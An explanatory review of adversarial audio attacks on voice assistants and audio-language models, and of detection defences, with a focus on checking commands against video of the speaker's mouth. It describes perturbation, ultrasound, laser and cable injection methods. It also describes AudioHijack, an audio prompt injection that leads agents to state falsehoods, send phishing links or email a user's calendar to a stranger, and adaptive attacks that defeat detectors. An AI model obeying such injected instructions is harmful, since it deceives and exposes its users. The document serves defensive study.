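# Using video of a speaker's mouth to detect adversarial audio attacks on voice assistants

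## Voice commands, adversarial sound and the idea of a visual check

Voice assistants act on spoken commands. They include smart speakers, the assistants in phones and cars, and newer software agents built on language models that accept audio. Researchers can make sounds that trigger a command while a person in the same room notices only music, noise or a quite different sentence. Sound altered or built so that a model interprets it differently from a human listener is called adversarial audio. Some household assistants now have a camera as well as a microphone. If the camera captures the speaker's mouth, the video provides a second record of what that person said, and a defence could compare it with the audio before the assistant acts.

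### From microphone to action

*Sok* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on voice-controlled systems, divides an assistant into a physical layer, a preprocessing layer, a kernel that interprets the speech and a service layer that responds. The physical layer is the microphone and its converter. In the most common type of microphone in current devices, sound waves move a small plate, which changes an electrical signal, and the converter turns that signal into a stream of numbers. Preprocessing filters the stream, typically keeping the band from 300 to 3,400 hertz, and reduces echo and noise. A command arrives in the same form whether it comes from a person or a television, with no label identifying its source, although a loudspeaker can leave faint traces that some defences look for.

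Most assistants do not act on speech until they detect a wake word, a fixed phrase such as "Hey Google". Google says its assistant stays in standby and sends nothing to the company's servers until it detects an activation. The wake word marks the start of a command but is poor evidence of who gave it. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes Siri starting up because someone nearby had said "Are you serious?" Some assistants also compare the voice with a stored profile of the owner.

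Next the assistant has to turn the sound into a request, using one of two designs. In the older one, a speech recogniser (ASR, for automatic speech recognition) cuts the signal into short overlapping frames, extracts features from each frame and maps the sequence to words. A separate program then works out from the text what the user wants. *X-Talk* (2025) calls this design a cascade and describes it as widely used, citing Google, Apple and Amazon. In the newer design, an audio-language model takes the sound itself as input and may produce a reply or an action without a transcript. *Step-Audio 2 Technical Report* (2025) gives delay and mismatches between the chained parts as the reasons for the move. However, *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) found that at least one such model behaves almost exactly like a cascade, so the two designs are not always distinct in practice.

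A camera-based defence that compares words with lip movements needs a transcript. If the assistant doesn't produce one, the defender has to run a second speech recogniser, which may well transcribe the user's real sentence while the assistant follows the attacker's command.

In the last step, the assistant carries out the command. Switching on a lamp does little harm if the command was false, but Li and colleagues list more harmful actions, including bank transfers, purchases and messages asking relatives for money, and Xu and colleagues add unlocking doors. Any check on the command has to finish before the assistant acts.

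### Adversarial sound and what the attacker knows

The simplest kind of adversarial audio starts from an ordinary recording and adds a small signal, the perturbation. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines an adversarial example as an input that resembles the original but changes the model's output to one the attacker chose. Ma, Petridis and Pantic (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks On Audiovisual Speech Recognition*, write the attacker's problem in this form:

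minimise J(f(x + δ), z), subject to ‖δ‖ < ε

Here x is the original recording, δ the perturbation, f the recogniser and z the phrase the attacker wants. J measures how far the recogniser's output is from z, and the attacker searches for the δ that makes J smallest. The limit ε caps the change to any single sample. A 16-bit recording stores each sample as a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767, so a cap of 256 lets the attacker change each sample by less than 1% of the largest possible value. The cap only approximates what people notice, because a change that is inaudible under loud music can be obvious in a quiet room. The same formula works for video, with pixels in place of sound samples.

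A targeted attack tries to make the recogniser output a chosen phrase z, while an untargeted attack only has to cause a recognition error. Attackers sometimes build adversarial audio from scratch instead of altering a harmless original.

How easily an attacker can find a suitable δ depends on their access to the system. White-box access means full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture under NIST's definition. An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate how each small change to the sound would shift the output, and use this to improve the perturbation step by step. With black-box access, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most submit inputs and observe the results. Gray-box access covers everything in between. Xu and colleagues regard black-box conditions as typical for commercial assistants, while attackers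 can learn far more about open-source models.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack to defeat it as well as the recogniser. NIST classifies adaptive attacks as white-box, but the distinction is useful here because an attacker may know every parameter of the recogniser without knowing that a camera is checking the result. A defence that catches only attackers who are unaware of it has passed a fairly easy test.

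### One movement, two records

Speech starts with air from the lungs. The vocal folds vibrate in the airstream or stand open, and the tongue, jaw, lips and soft palate change the sound by reshaping the passage above them. These moving parts are called articulators, and a camera can record some of them. To say "b", for example, a speaker must close the lips, which stops the airflow and is immediately visible.

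A microphone and a camera therefore record the same movements in different ways. The face, the vocal tract and the sound vary together because they share a single cause, according to Scholes, Skipper and Johnston (2020) in *The interrelationship between the face and vocal tract configuration during audiovisual speech*. The most obvious link is between the size of the mouth opening and the sound's envelope, the slow rise and fall of its loudness. Chandrasekaran, Trubanova and colleagues (2009) report in *The Natural Statistics of Audiovisual Speech* that both fluctuate about two to seven times a second, roughly the pace of syllables. Such links carry over from one speaker to another, according to *Modulation transfer functions for audiovisual speech*. A defence based on them could therefore work for a visitor as well as for the owner.

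Video and audio of speech do not line up perfectly. Schwartz and Savariaux (2014) argue in *No, There Is No 150 ms Lead of Visual Speech* that the mouth moves visibly well before the sound at the start of an utterance, but that shape and sound change more or less together once speech is under way. In running speech, they report, the sound is usually between 40 milliseconds ahead of the visible movement and 200 milliseconds behind it. A visual check has to tolerate that range. Video also does not show most of the tongue or any of the vocal folds, so different words can look alike.

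The user's mouth doesn't produce the sound from a loudspeaker or a calculated perturbation, so neither should match the mouth's movements unless the attacker deliberately makes it match. A visual check relies on this mismatch, but this reasoning doesn't show how reliably a machine can measure it in an ordinary kitchen.

### Four cases

An attack's effect on the match between mouth movements and sound depends on what the user is doing at the time and which streams the attacker controls. The expectations for the four cases below come from reasoning about the physics of speech, not from measurements.

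In the first case, a command arrives while no visible person is speaking. For example, a television advertisement carries a hidden order for goods while the owner of a smart display sits reading in front of it. The camera shows a closed mouth, or no mouth at all if the owner has left the room. This should be the easiest case, provided the assistant refuses commands when the camera shows no moving lips.

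In the second case, the user speaks and a perturbation changes the words recognised. For example, a woman says "set a timer for ten minutes", a compromised loudspeaker adds a faint noise, and the recogniser outputs "open the garage door". Her lips move in time with most of the sound, since the perturbation is weak compared with her voice. Timing may therefore reveal little, but the recognised words should match her lip movements poorly.

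In case 3, a hidden instruction accompanies the user's genuine speech. For example, a man asks about tomorrow's weather while music is playing, and the music carries an instruction to forward his messages to a stranger. The assistant may answer his question and also forward the messages. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks of this family on audio-language models. The man's lip movements match his own words, so a visual check can only catch the part of the request that they don't account for. Much the same difficulty arises if he is chatting to a guest and hasn't addressed the assistant.

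In case 4, the attacker alters the video too. For example, a malicious app on the family tablet changes both the microphone signal and the camera picture before they reach the assistant. The owner's lips then appear to form the attacker's command, so the video is no longer an independent record. Xu and colleagues assume in their survey that the assistant runs on a platform nobody has tampered with. Case 4 requires either that this assumption is false or that someone has put a false face in front of the camera.

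### Three uses of video

Engineers use mouth video in three ways that are easy to confuse, and a good result for one does not mean the others work.

The oldest way of using mouth video is fusion, in which an audiovisual speech recogniser (AVSR) combines information extracted from the sound and the video to produce one transcript. This is meant to improve accuracy, especially in noise. If the sound and the lip movements conflict, the recogniser still outputs words, without flagging the mismatch. Adding video might make an attack harder, but that claim about robustness needs its own evidence.

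A synchrony check scores how closely the sound and the lip movement rise and fall together. It needs no transcript, so it can be used with an audio-language model, but it does not show which words the assistant recognised. Ma and colleagues keep this check separate from fusion by feeding the same clip to both an audiovisual recogniser and a different network that scores synchrony.

A word check needs a transcript and tests whether its words could have produced the lip movements in the video. In principle, it can detect a false sentence with the same rhythm as the true one, but it fails when the true and false words look the same on the lips.

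A neuroscience experiment illustrates the difference between the two checks. In *Articulatory timing and form support distinct neural benefits during audiovisual speech*, Nidiffer, O'Sullivan and Lalor (2026) covered a speaker's mouth with a blurred oval that widened and narrowed with the lips, which preserved the timing of the movements but hid the mouth's shape. A pure synchrony check could still work from that oval, but a word check would lose most of the information it needs. Trained synchrony networks may also use some information about shape, so the two checks may be less distinct in practice.

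Some consumer products already contain parts of a visual check. *Look and Talk* (Nguyen and Chaudhuri, 2022) describes a feature that lets people address Google's Nest Hub Max without a wake word. The device finds a face, estimates its distance, matches it to an enrolled user and estimates the direction of gaze. It then runs active speaker detection, which uses five video frames and half a second of audio to decide whether the visible person is the one talking. After that, it matches the voice, transcribes the request and judges whether the user meant it for the assistant. Google built the feature for convenience, and as long as the device also accepts a spoken wake word with nobody in view, an attacker in Case 1 can use the wake word instead. Amazon has also announced a smart speaker with a built-in camera, but the uses listed in Business Standard's *Amazon unveils five new Alexa-powered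 Echo devices for home* include reading a board game's box and looking in on a room, not checking who spoke.

### Measuring a detector

A detector usually gives each recording a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. A false alarm is a genuine command that the detector flags. A missed attack is an attack that it lets through. Suppose a detector scores three attacks at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four genuine commands at 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The threshold decides which error the household suffers more often:

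| Threshold | Missed attacks | False alarms | F1 for attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 0.50 |

F1 combines precision (the share of flagged recordings that are attacks) and recall (the share of attacks that the detector flags). It equals twice their product divided by their sum. At a threshold of 0.50, the detector flags three recordings, including two of the three attacks, so precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3. F1 for the genuine commands, calculated in the same way, is 0.75, and Ma and colleagues report the average of the two scores.

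AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that the detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random genuine command. It does not depend on a threshold, and a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, while 1 is perfect. The example has three attacks and four genuine commands, which make twelve pairs. The attack scored 0.9 scores higher than all four genuine commands, the one scored 0.6 higher than three and the one scored 0.3 higher than two, so the AUC is 9/12, or 0.75.

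Neither figure is enough to tell whether people could tolerate the detector. Test sets often contain similar numbers of attacks and genuine commands, but in a home nearly every command is genuine. If a family gives thirty commands a day, a detector with a 10% false-alarm rate would wrongly refuse about three of them, even if the family never faces an attack.

Word error rate (WER) is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in the recogniser's output, divided by the number of words spoken. It measures the accuracy of the recogniser, not the detector. If the user says "turn off the kitchen light" and the recogniser outputs "turn on the light now", one word is wrong, one is missing and one is extra, so the rate is 3/5, or 60%. The rate can exceed 100%. If the user says "stop" and the recogniser outputs "unlock the door", one word is wrong and two are extra, so the rate is 300%. Studies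 of attacks may instead compare the output with the attacker's target phrase, in which case a rate of zero means the attack succeeded completely. A low rate against the user's own words doesn't guarantee safety, because changing only "off" to "on" in the first example reverses the command but gives a rate of just 20%.

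## How an attacker gets a command into the sound

An attacker can compute changes to a recording, drive the microphone with something other than audible sound, or play an ordinary spoken command through a loudspeaker. The method matters to a camera-based defence because it largely determines what the user's mouth is doing when the command arrives. Most of the success rates below date from before 2025 and describe models and products that have since changed, so they do not measure current risk. The exception is the 2026 work on audio-language models at the end.

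### Calculated perturbations

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a neural speech recogniser, with full knowledge of its parameters. Their attack uses the formula given earlier. Each time they find a solution, they lower the limit on the perturbation δ and search again, until the search fails. The last δ that worked is about as quiet as the method can make it. The search takes many small steps because a single calculated step, though often enough to fool an image classifier, did not produce a chosen phrase in DeepSpeech.

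They measure the perturbation in decibels relative to the original recording x, using the largest sample value in each:

dBₓ(δ) = 20 log₁₀(max|δ|) − 20 log₁₀(max|x|)

Every 20 decibels is a factor of ten in amplitude, so at −20 dB the perturbation's peak is a tenth of the recording's peak, and at −40 dB it is a hundredth.

Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings from a public speech collection and chose ten wrong target phrases for each. Every attack produced an exact transcription of its target phrase. The mean perturbation was −31 dB, so its peak was about one thirty-fifth of the original's. They compare this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. But their 95% interval runs from −45 dB to −15 dB, and at −15 dB the perturbation's peak is nearly a fifth of the speech's, which many people would presumably notice. They report no listening test but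 invite readers to judge the samples.

The attack also worked when the original sound was music instead of speech, though the perturbation to five-second classical clips was louder, with a mean of −20 dB. An empty transcript was the easiest to produce, and a perturbation below −45 dB could make DeepSpeech transcribe nothing. An attacker could therefore delete a command as well as insert one. If a command were deleted, a camera would record moving lips while the transcript stayed empty, and a defence that looks only for words without matching lip movements would miss the attack.

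Adding a little random noise, too weak to disturb the recognition of ordinary speech, removed the false transcription these perturbations produced. Carlini and Wagner could build versions that survived noise or MP3 compression, but these were roughly 10 dB and 15 dB louder, respectively. None of their examples worked after being played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded by a microphone, so in 2018 the attacker still needed a way to send the file directly to the recogniser.

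The attacker in this experiment also had the whole recording in advance. Submitting such a file while the user sits silent creates Case 1, a command with no visible person speaking, and the camera would record a closed mouth. Case 2, in which a perturbation changes what the user is saying at that moment, is harder to create this way because the perturbation would have to work on a sentence nobody has spoken yet.

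### Hiding the change from a listener

Humans can hear frequencies from about 20 hertz to 20 kilohertz. A sound's intensity has to increase about eightfold before it seems twice as loud, according to *The Faults in our ASRs* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020). A loud sound also makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking.

Psychoacoustic hiding exploits masking. The attacker limits the perturbation at each time and frequency to what the original sound would cover up, instead of setting one cap for the whole recording. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks*, describe this as placing the perturbation close to the frequencies of the original signal, and say it suits white-box attacks, where a very small perturbation is enough. Black-box attacks usually need a stronger perturbation, which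 is harder to hide, especially when it has to travel through a room.

Psychoacoustic hiding is also vulnerable to filtering. A recogniser doesn't need the parts of a sound that people cannot hear, so a defender can remove them with little loss. Chen and colleagues left psychoacoustic hiding out of their comparisons for this reason, citing earlier work in which simple filtering removed such perturbations.

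Hiding the perturbation doesn't affect the video, because the user's lips move the same way whether or not the perturbation is audible. But a well-hidden perturbation makes the user less likely to notice the attack and cancel the command.

### From a file to a room

Sound loses energy on its way to a microphone, and walls and furniture add echoes, so a perturbation calculated for a clean file often stops working when played aloud. To counter this, attackers have restricted the perturbation to frequencies that travel well and included simulated room echoes in the calculation. Wang and colleagues found that such attacks still worked better in some environments than in others.

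A second obstacle is that attackers rarely have a commercial assistant's parameters. With image classifiers, an attacker can often calculate a perturbation on one model and use it against another. Abdullah and colleagues found that this almost never works for optimised attacks on speech recognisers. It failed even between two copies of a recogniser with the same design, training data, settings and random starting point. An attacker can instead send the target system many slightly different sounds and learn from its responses. One such attack, OCCAM, needed up to 30,000 queries for a commercial service.

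In 2023, Wang and colleagues retested several published attacks on commercial systems. They sent audio files to three online speech-to-text services, then played the sounds through a loudspeaker to five voice assistants. The table gives the number of successes in ten attempts.

| Attack | Google service | Amazon service | Microsoft service | Google Home | Echo | Siri | Bixby | Cortana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
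| Perturbation built against DeepSpeech | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Devil's Whisper: command hidden in music | 10 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SpecPatch: short burst added to speech | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SMACK: speech with altered rhythm and intonation | 8 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden voice commands: distorted speech | 9 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ten attempts is a small sample, but the attacks succeeded far less often when played in a room than when sent as files. Devil's Whisper is the clearest example, as it succeeded every time on two services but never on any device. To find out why, Wang and colleagues mixed an undisguised command into the same music at the same power and played it to the assistants. The assistants recognised it, so the music was not drowning out the command. The researchers attribute the drop to processing inside the devices,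 which they think removes the hidden signal. The results for Siri and Bixby may have a simpler cause. Neither had an open speech service that the testers could use to calculate an attack, so they had to use samples made for other systems.

Making the perturbation louder doesn't necessarily help the attacker, because some assistants ignore noisy input. When Wang and colleagues played genuine wake-up commands over white noise 5 dB quieter than the voice, Siri responded to 20% of them, Bixby to none, and Google's assistant to 70%.

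The attacks that worked on devices sounded like speech. The distorted commands remained partly intelligible, and SMACK can only produce phrases close to what a person hears, such as "an iPhone is coming" for "typhoon is coming". At the end of 2023, no hidden command that a listener would take for pure music had worked on a household device in these tests. The assistants of 2026 may respond differently.

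When a loudspeaker plays such a sound and nobody is talking, this is Case 1 again. If someone is talking while the music plays, it is Case 3, in which a hidden command accompanies real speech, and the camera would record natural lip movements that match part of the sound.

### Changing a sentence as the user speaks

*PhantomSound* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that does create Case 2 in a room. The attacker first records the victim saying a command word such as "open" or "on", then queries a commercial speech service to find a short sound that changes how the service transcribes that word. A hidden loudspeaker plays this sound the next time the victim gives the command. The victim's own voice makes up most of the signal, so the added sound needs to alter only a small part of it.

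Guo and colleagues report that the black-box attack takes about 300 queries and five minutes to cause a recognition error, and about 1,500 queries and 25 minutes to produce a chosen result. They also report success over the air against five commercial devices. Liveness detectors try to tell a live speaker from a loudspeaker, but a real person is speaking during this attack, and it got past three such detectors more than 95% of the time.

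These results still need independent confirmation. In the survey, SpecPatch, which also adds a short sound to the user's speech, failed in every attempt. That result may not apply to PhantomSound, which, unlike SpecPatch, does not rely on knowing the target model. The survey did not retest PhantomSound, although two of the survey's authors had worked on both attacks.

In this attack, the camera would record the user saying the true command, and the mouth movements would match nearly all of the sound. If the added sound replaces one speech sound lasting a tenth of a second, a camera running at 25 frames per second would capture only two or three frames of conflicting movement. This number is estimated from the frame rate.

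### Ultrasound, light and the charging cable

Some attacks exploit the physics of the microphone instead of a weakness in the recogniser. The best-known method uses ultrasound. The attacker shifts a spoken command to frequencies above 20 kilohertz, which people cannot hear. The microphone distorts the signal slightly, and this distortion creates a copy of the speech in the audible range. The assistant's filters remove the ultrasound but keep the copy, so the recogniser receives an ordinary spoken command although people nearby hear nothing.

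An attacker can also use a laser to send a command. If the beam's brightness follows the waveform of a spoken command, a microphone in the beam can produce an electrical signal as though the sound had reached it. Guo and colleagues also mention injecting commands through solid surfaces, such as the table under a phone.

*GhostTalk* (Wang, Guo and Yan, 2022) sends commands through a charging cable instead of through the air. Many phones use the same port for charging and for headphones, so an attacker who has replaced the cable of a rented power bank can feed a signal into the phone as if it came from a headset microphone. The cable can also imitate a press of the headset's button, which starts the assistant without a wake word and so avoids the check on the owner's voice. Because the cable carries the assistant's spoken answers back to the attacker, the attacker can hold a conversation with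 it, for example to learn a home address. The attack injected commands into all nine phones tested.

That 100% applies only when the owner has left the phone alone while it charges, perhaps in a handbag. Ultrasonic attacks also have conditions. According to Wang, Guo and Yan, the earlier over-the-air attacks needed a quiet environment, an attacker close to the device, and samples of the victim's voice to wake an assistant that recognises its owner.

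All of these attacks normally create Case 1. During an ultrasonic or laser attack on a smart display, the camera would record an empty room or a person with a closed mouth. If the target were a phone in a bag, the camera would record darkness. Refusing commands without visible lip movement should stop the attack in either situation, but it would also block a genuine command given through a headset to a phone in a pocket. How the signal reaches the microphone doesn't affect the video, so a visual check would not need to recognise ultrasound or laser light.

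### Commands that anyone could hear

The simplest attack is to play an undisguised spoken command through a loudspeaker when nobody is near enough to object. The main technical obstacle is the assistant's check on the speaker's voice, which is stricter on some assistants than on others. Wang and colleagues reported in 2023 that any voice could wake Alexa, which checked the speaker only for some sensitive actions such as purchases, while Siri and Bixby compared the wake phrase with the owner's voice. In their tests, voice clones made from one short sample of the owner's speech never woke Siri or Bixby. The best cloning method, which needed more recordings, still failed in at least half the attempts.

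The loudspeaker can even be the assistant's own. Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022), in *ALEXA VERSUS ALEXA*, found that an Amazon Echo would obey commands in audio it was playing. The audio could come from a radio stream the attacker controlled or from a nearby device connected by Bluetooth. An Echo normally lowers its volume when it detects the wake word, which cuts off the rest of a longer command. They found a second flaw that kept the volume up and, on average, doubled the recognition rate.

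Using that flaw, the researchers turned off the lights in one author's home in 93% of attempts, called chosen numbers in 73%, and altered a linked calendar in 88%. Every attempt to buy something resulted in a purchase, though once it was the wrong product. Amazon rated the vulnerabilities as medium severity. These figures are for Echo devices as they worked in 2022.

Esposito and colleagues used plain synthetic speech for these tests. They had also tried adversarial commands made with published tools, but too few succeeded for an attacker to rely on them. The survey likewise found that clear speech was more dependable than disguised speech on devices.

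The drawback for the attacker is that people can hear the command. In a trial in three households, everyone in the same room or an adjacent one heard it, as did two-thirds of people behind a closed door. Nobody heard it from rooms further away. An attacker would therefore wait until the room was empty, which produces the simplest form of Case 1, where the camera records no face.

The researchers also used a self-issued command to open a malicious voice app, which then answered the household in Alexa's place and captured all 41 commands that people gave during the trial. A camera could expose the false command that opened the app but not the conversations that followed, because people really were speaking to the device and their lips would have matched every word.

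### AudioHijack and audio-language models

Chen and colleagues attacked audio-language models instead of speech recognisers. In their setting, an outsider tampers with audio before a user asks an assistant about it, for example to summarise a meeting or name a song. The outsider can neither hear nor change the user's request. Their attack, AudioHijack, makes the model produce a response the attacker chose, such as agreeing to download a file, rather than a false transcript. The model then tends to act as though the user had asked for it.

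The search for the altered audio minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

L_adv + α·L_pen + β·L_att

L_adv measures how far the model's reply is from the attacker's target, averaged over many different user requests so that the attack doesn't depend on any one request. L_pen increases as the audio departs from a natural-sounding version of the original. L_att increases when the altered audio gets too little attention, which is the model's internal weighting of how strongly each part of the input affects the next word. The method reshapes the sound so that the change resembles the echo of a room, rather than adding noise. The calculation requires the model's architecture and parameters, which are public for many audio-language models.

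Chen and colleagues tested 13 models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters, including Qwen2-Audio, Kimi-Audio and Voxtral-Mini. They tried to make the models claim that they could not hear, refuse requests, state falsehoods, pass on phishing links or adopt a different persona. They tested each altered clip with 100 user requests that had not been used to create it, for 13,000 trials in all. Three other language models judged whether the intended behaviour had occurred. Averaged over the models, the attack succeeded in 84% to 94% of trials, depending on the category of behaviour. SpeechGPT was much less vulnerable, at 15% to 42%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the fact that it converts audio into a small set of 1,000 sound units, which gives the attacker fewer options.

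They tested unauthorised actions separately, on the three models that could use tools such as web search and email. Average success ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the task. The paper's abstract gives the same range, but both figures are averages over these three models, not all 13. The lowest average, 79%, was for the most harmful task, reading the user's calendar and emailing it to a stranger. Ultravox-v5 did this in 95% of trials and Phi-4-Multimodal in 83%. Voxtral-Mini did it in 59%, because it often asked for confirmation before sending the email.

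The evidence that listeners would not notice the attack is weaker than the evidence that it works. The alteration was faint by acoustic measures, with the signal averaging more than 28 dB above it for each type of sound. But Chen and colleagues measured this against a copy of the original that already had an echo added, so the echo did not count as a change, and they did not test the audio on human listeners. The attack also succeeded less often in longer clips. A 15-second altered passage worked in 97% of trials within a one-minute clip but in only 58% within a ten-minute clip, where a 30-second passage raised the rate to 89%.

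The attack also worked on three commercial voice agents, two from Mistral AI and one from Microsoft. For each kind of misbehaviour, Chen and colleagues took 50 samples that had already worked on a related public model and sent them to the agents through the companies' programming interfaces. Unauthorised tool use succeeded in 58% of attempts on Microsoft's agent and in 65% and 41% on Mistral's. Across all categories, success ranged from 14% to 98%. Because the samples were preselected, these rates overstate the chance that a newly made sample would succeed. The researchers did not play the sounds through the air or test smart speakers and phones, where the earlier attacks became much less effective.

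None of the defences tested used video. A prompt warning the model about injected instructions, with examples, reduced the attack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points in four of the six categories, the exceptions being refusals and phishing links. Asking the model to review its own reply exposed 28% of attacks, with 4% false alarms. A detector that compared the model's outputs before and after hiding part of the audio reached an AUC of 0.71 to 0.85, while one that distorted the sound instead stayed below 0.6. Inspecting the model's attention worked best, with 98% precision and 93% recall. When the attacker knew about this detector and adjusted the attack to have less effect on the model's attention, recall fell to 69%, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points.

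If the user asks about the audio aloud, AudioHijack creates Case 3. The camera records someone asking for the name of a song, and their lips match the words. A separate recogniser would probably not expose the attack either, because the attacker's instruction first appears as words in the model's reply. In an online meeting, the attacker could appear on camera speaking harmless sentences, with matching lips, while the alteration is in the echo of their voice.

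Case 1 arises when an agent fetches audio from web pages or messages by itself, possibly with no camera running. Requiring moving lips would then block legitimate unattended work as well as the attack. A visual check could still help if the system linked each sensitive action to words the user had visibly spoken, but that requires more than comparing a face with a soundtrack, and Chen and colleagues did not test it.

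## Defences that do not use a camera

A camera is worth adding only if it detects attacks that the assistant's existing hardware misses. Smart speakers usually have several microphones, and a phone can use its loudspeaker and microphone as sonar. Researchers have used this equipment to look for signs of tampering in the sound and to check that a living person produced it. Most of the systems below date from 2018 to 2021, and the recognisers involved are older than those in current assistants.

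### Transcribing the sound twice

Carlini and Wagner found that a little random noise removed the false transcription from an altered recording, while ordinary speech survived it. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, turn this fragility into a test. The recogniser C transcribes the recording x as it arrived, and again after a transformation g that discards some of its detail. The detector flags the recording if

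CER(C(x), C(g(x))) > t

where t is the alarm threshold. CER, the character error rate, is the number of single-character edits that turn one transcript into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. In one example, a speaker said "I'm sure I don't know what you're talking about" and DeepSpeech transcribed the altered recording as "browse to evil dot com". After one of the transformations, the transcript went back to the speaker's own sentence, apart from a missing letter.

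Hussain and colleagues tried five transformations. Three simple ones round each sample to fewer bits, lower the sampling rate and restore it, or quieten the highest and lowest frequencies. The other two rebuild the speech from a compact description. The Mel method keeps only the energy in each of 80 frequency bands, spaced roughly as human hearing spaces them, and estimates the rest of the waveform. Linear predictive coding (LPC) treats the vocal tract as a filter and predicts each sample from the 20 before it. The defender keeps the filter and replaces the original sound source with random noise.

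The detector was tested on 100 genuine recordings and altered versions from four published attacks, and its AUC was at least 0.91 for every combination. Untargeted perturbations were the hardest to detect, because they garble the sentence instead of replacing it with a very different one. For two of the targeted attacks, the detector caught a very high proportion of altered recordings with no false alarms. But a true false-alarm rate of about 3% could still produce none in 100 recordings, and at that rate a family that gives thirty commands a day would have roughly one refused daily.

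An attacker who knows about the test needs both transcripts to contain the target phrase z. Hussain and colleagues built that attack too, with full knowledge of the recogniser and the transformation:

minimise ℓ(x + δ, z) + ℓ(g(x + δ), z), subject to max|δ| < ε

Here ℓ measures how far the recogniser's output is from z. Without a defence, the perturbation peaked 45 dB below the speech. The table gives the results with each defence. For the last two rows, the researchers allowed a much louder perturbation.

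| Transformation | AUC, attacker unaware | AUC, attacker aware | Peak of the aware attacker's perturbation, relative to the speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quieter high and low frequencies | 1.00 | 0.45 | −44.1 dB |
| Fewer bits | 0.99 | 0.11 | −36.7 dB |
| Lower sampling rate | 1.00 | 0.31 | −32.7 dB |
| LPC | 1.00 | 0.94 | −29.4 dB |
| Mel | 1.00 | 0.97 | −29.4 dB |
| LPC, louder attack | – | 0.21 | −16.7 dB |
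| Mel, louder attack | – | 0.48 | −15.1 dB |

An AUC below 0.5 means the detector rated the attacks as less suspicious than genuine speech, so the simple transformations failed completely. To defeat filtering, the attacker had to make the perturbation only about 1 dB louder than against an undefended recogniser. Defeating Mel and LPC took about 30 dB more, which someone in the room would probably hear. Mel and LPC therefore offer real protection when the user is present, but very little when the room is empty.

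### Comparing a part with the whole

A recogniser should transcribe the first half of a genuine sentence much the same way whether or not it also receives the second half. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* that a perturbation calculated for the whole recording would break this consistency. Their detector transcribes the start of the recording by itself and compares the result with the start of the full transcript.

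The first half of "then good bye said the rats and they went home" was transcribed as "then good bye said the raps", which is close to the start of the full sentence. DeepSpeech transcribed an altered recording as "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", but the first half alone came out as "he goes cancer". Using word error rate to measure the difference, the detector reached an AUC of 0.94 on one speech collection and 0.93 on another. It also flagged every test sample of a command hidden in a song.

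The recordings averaged about four seconds. Yang and colleagues left out a set of one-second commands, such as "stop" and "on", because sounds that short have little structure over time to check. People give voice assistants many commands this short.

Yang and colleagues also attacked their own detector. Altering only the opening portion of a recording worked in 2% of attempts, and joining two separately altered halves failed. Searching for changes to the opening portion and the whole recording together worked better, lowering the AUC to 0.61 when the attacker knew where the detector would cut the recording. When the detector chose the cut at random, the AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.89, and they concluded that the method resisted adaptive attacks.

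*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) overturned that conclusion. The attackers in the original tests could make the perturbation as large as they liked, so they should always have succeeded, and their failures suggested a fault in the attack. The new attack searched for a single perturbation that would make the recogniser transcribe the whole recording as the target phrase, and its first quarter, half and three-quarters as the matching openings of that phrase. Every altered recording then produced the target phrase and passed the detector, even when the cuts were random. The median perturbation had a peak of 46 on the 16-bit scale, compared with 41 for an undefended recogniser, a difference of about 1 dB.

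An attacker may not need to know about the detector to evade it. In *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019) split speech into component frequencies or trends and discard weak components that recognisers rely on but people can do without. This takes fewer than 15 queries to the target system. The attacker can't choose the resulting words, so the method can spoil a command but not insert one. They report that temporal dependency did no better than guessing against this attack. This is probably because the attack doesn't impose a target phrase on the whole recording, so the transcripts of the part and the whole can contain the same errors.

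### Removing what people cannot hear

Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *DOMPTEUR*, accept that attackers will always find some perturbation that works, and try to ensure that people can hear it. Their system divides the sound into short time slices and narrow frequency bands. It deletes every component whose level S satisfies

S ≤ H + Φ

where H is the hearing threshold at that moment and frequency, including the masking effect of louder sounds nearby. The margin Φ controls how much else goes. At 0 dB the filter removes what an average listener can't hear, and at higher settings it also removes faint audible sound. A second filter discards everything below 200 hertz and above 7,000 hertz.

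The researchers then retrained Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser, on the filtered speech. Unmodified Kaldi had a word error rate of 5.9% on ordinary speech and 8.7% on filtered speech, so it had been relying on inaudible detail. Retraining reduced the error rate on filtered speech to 6.1%.

The adaptive attacker had full knowledge of both filters and 50 recordings of about five seconds each, with "send secret financial report" as the target phrase. All 50 attacks succeeded at Φ = 0, 46 at 6 dB, 27 at 9 dB and two at 12 dB. None succeeded at 14 dB, but the word error rate on genuine speech had risen to 7.8% at that setting.

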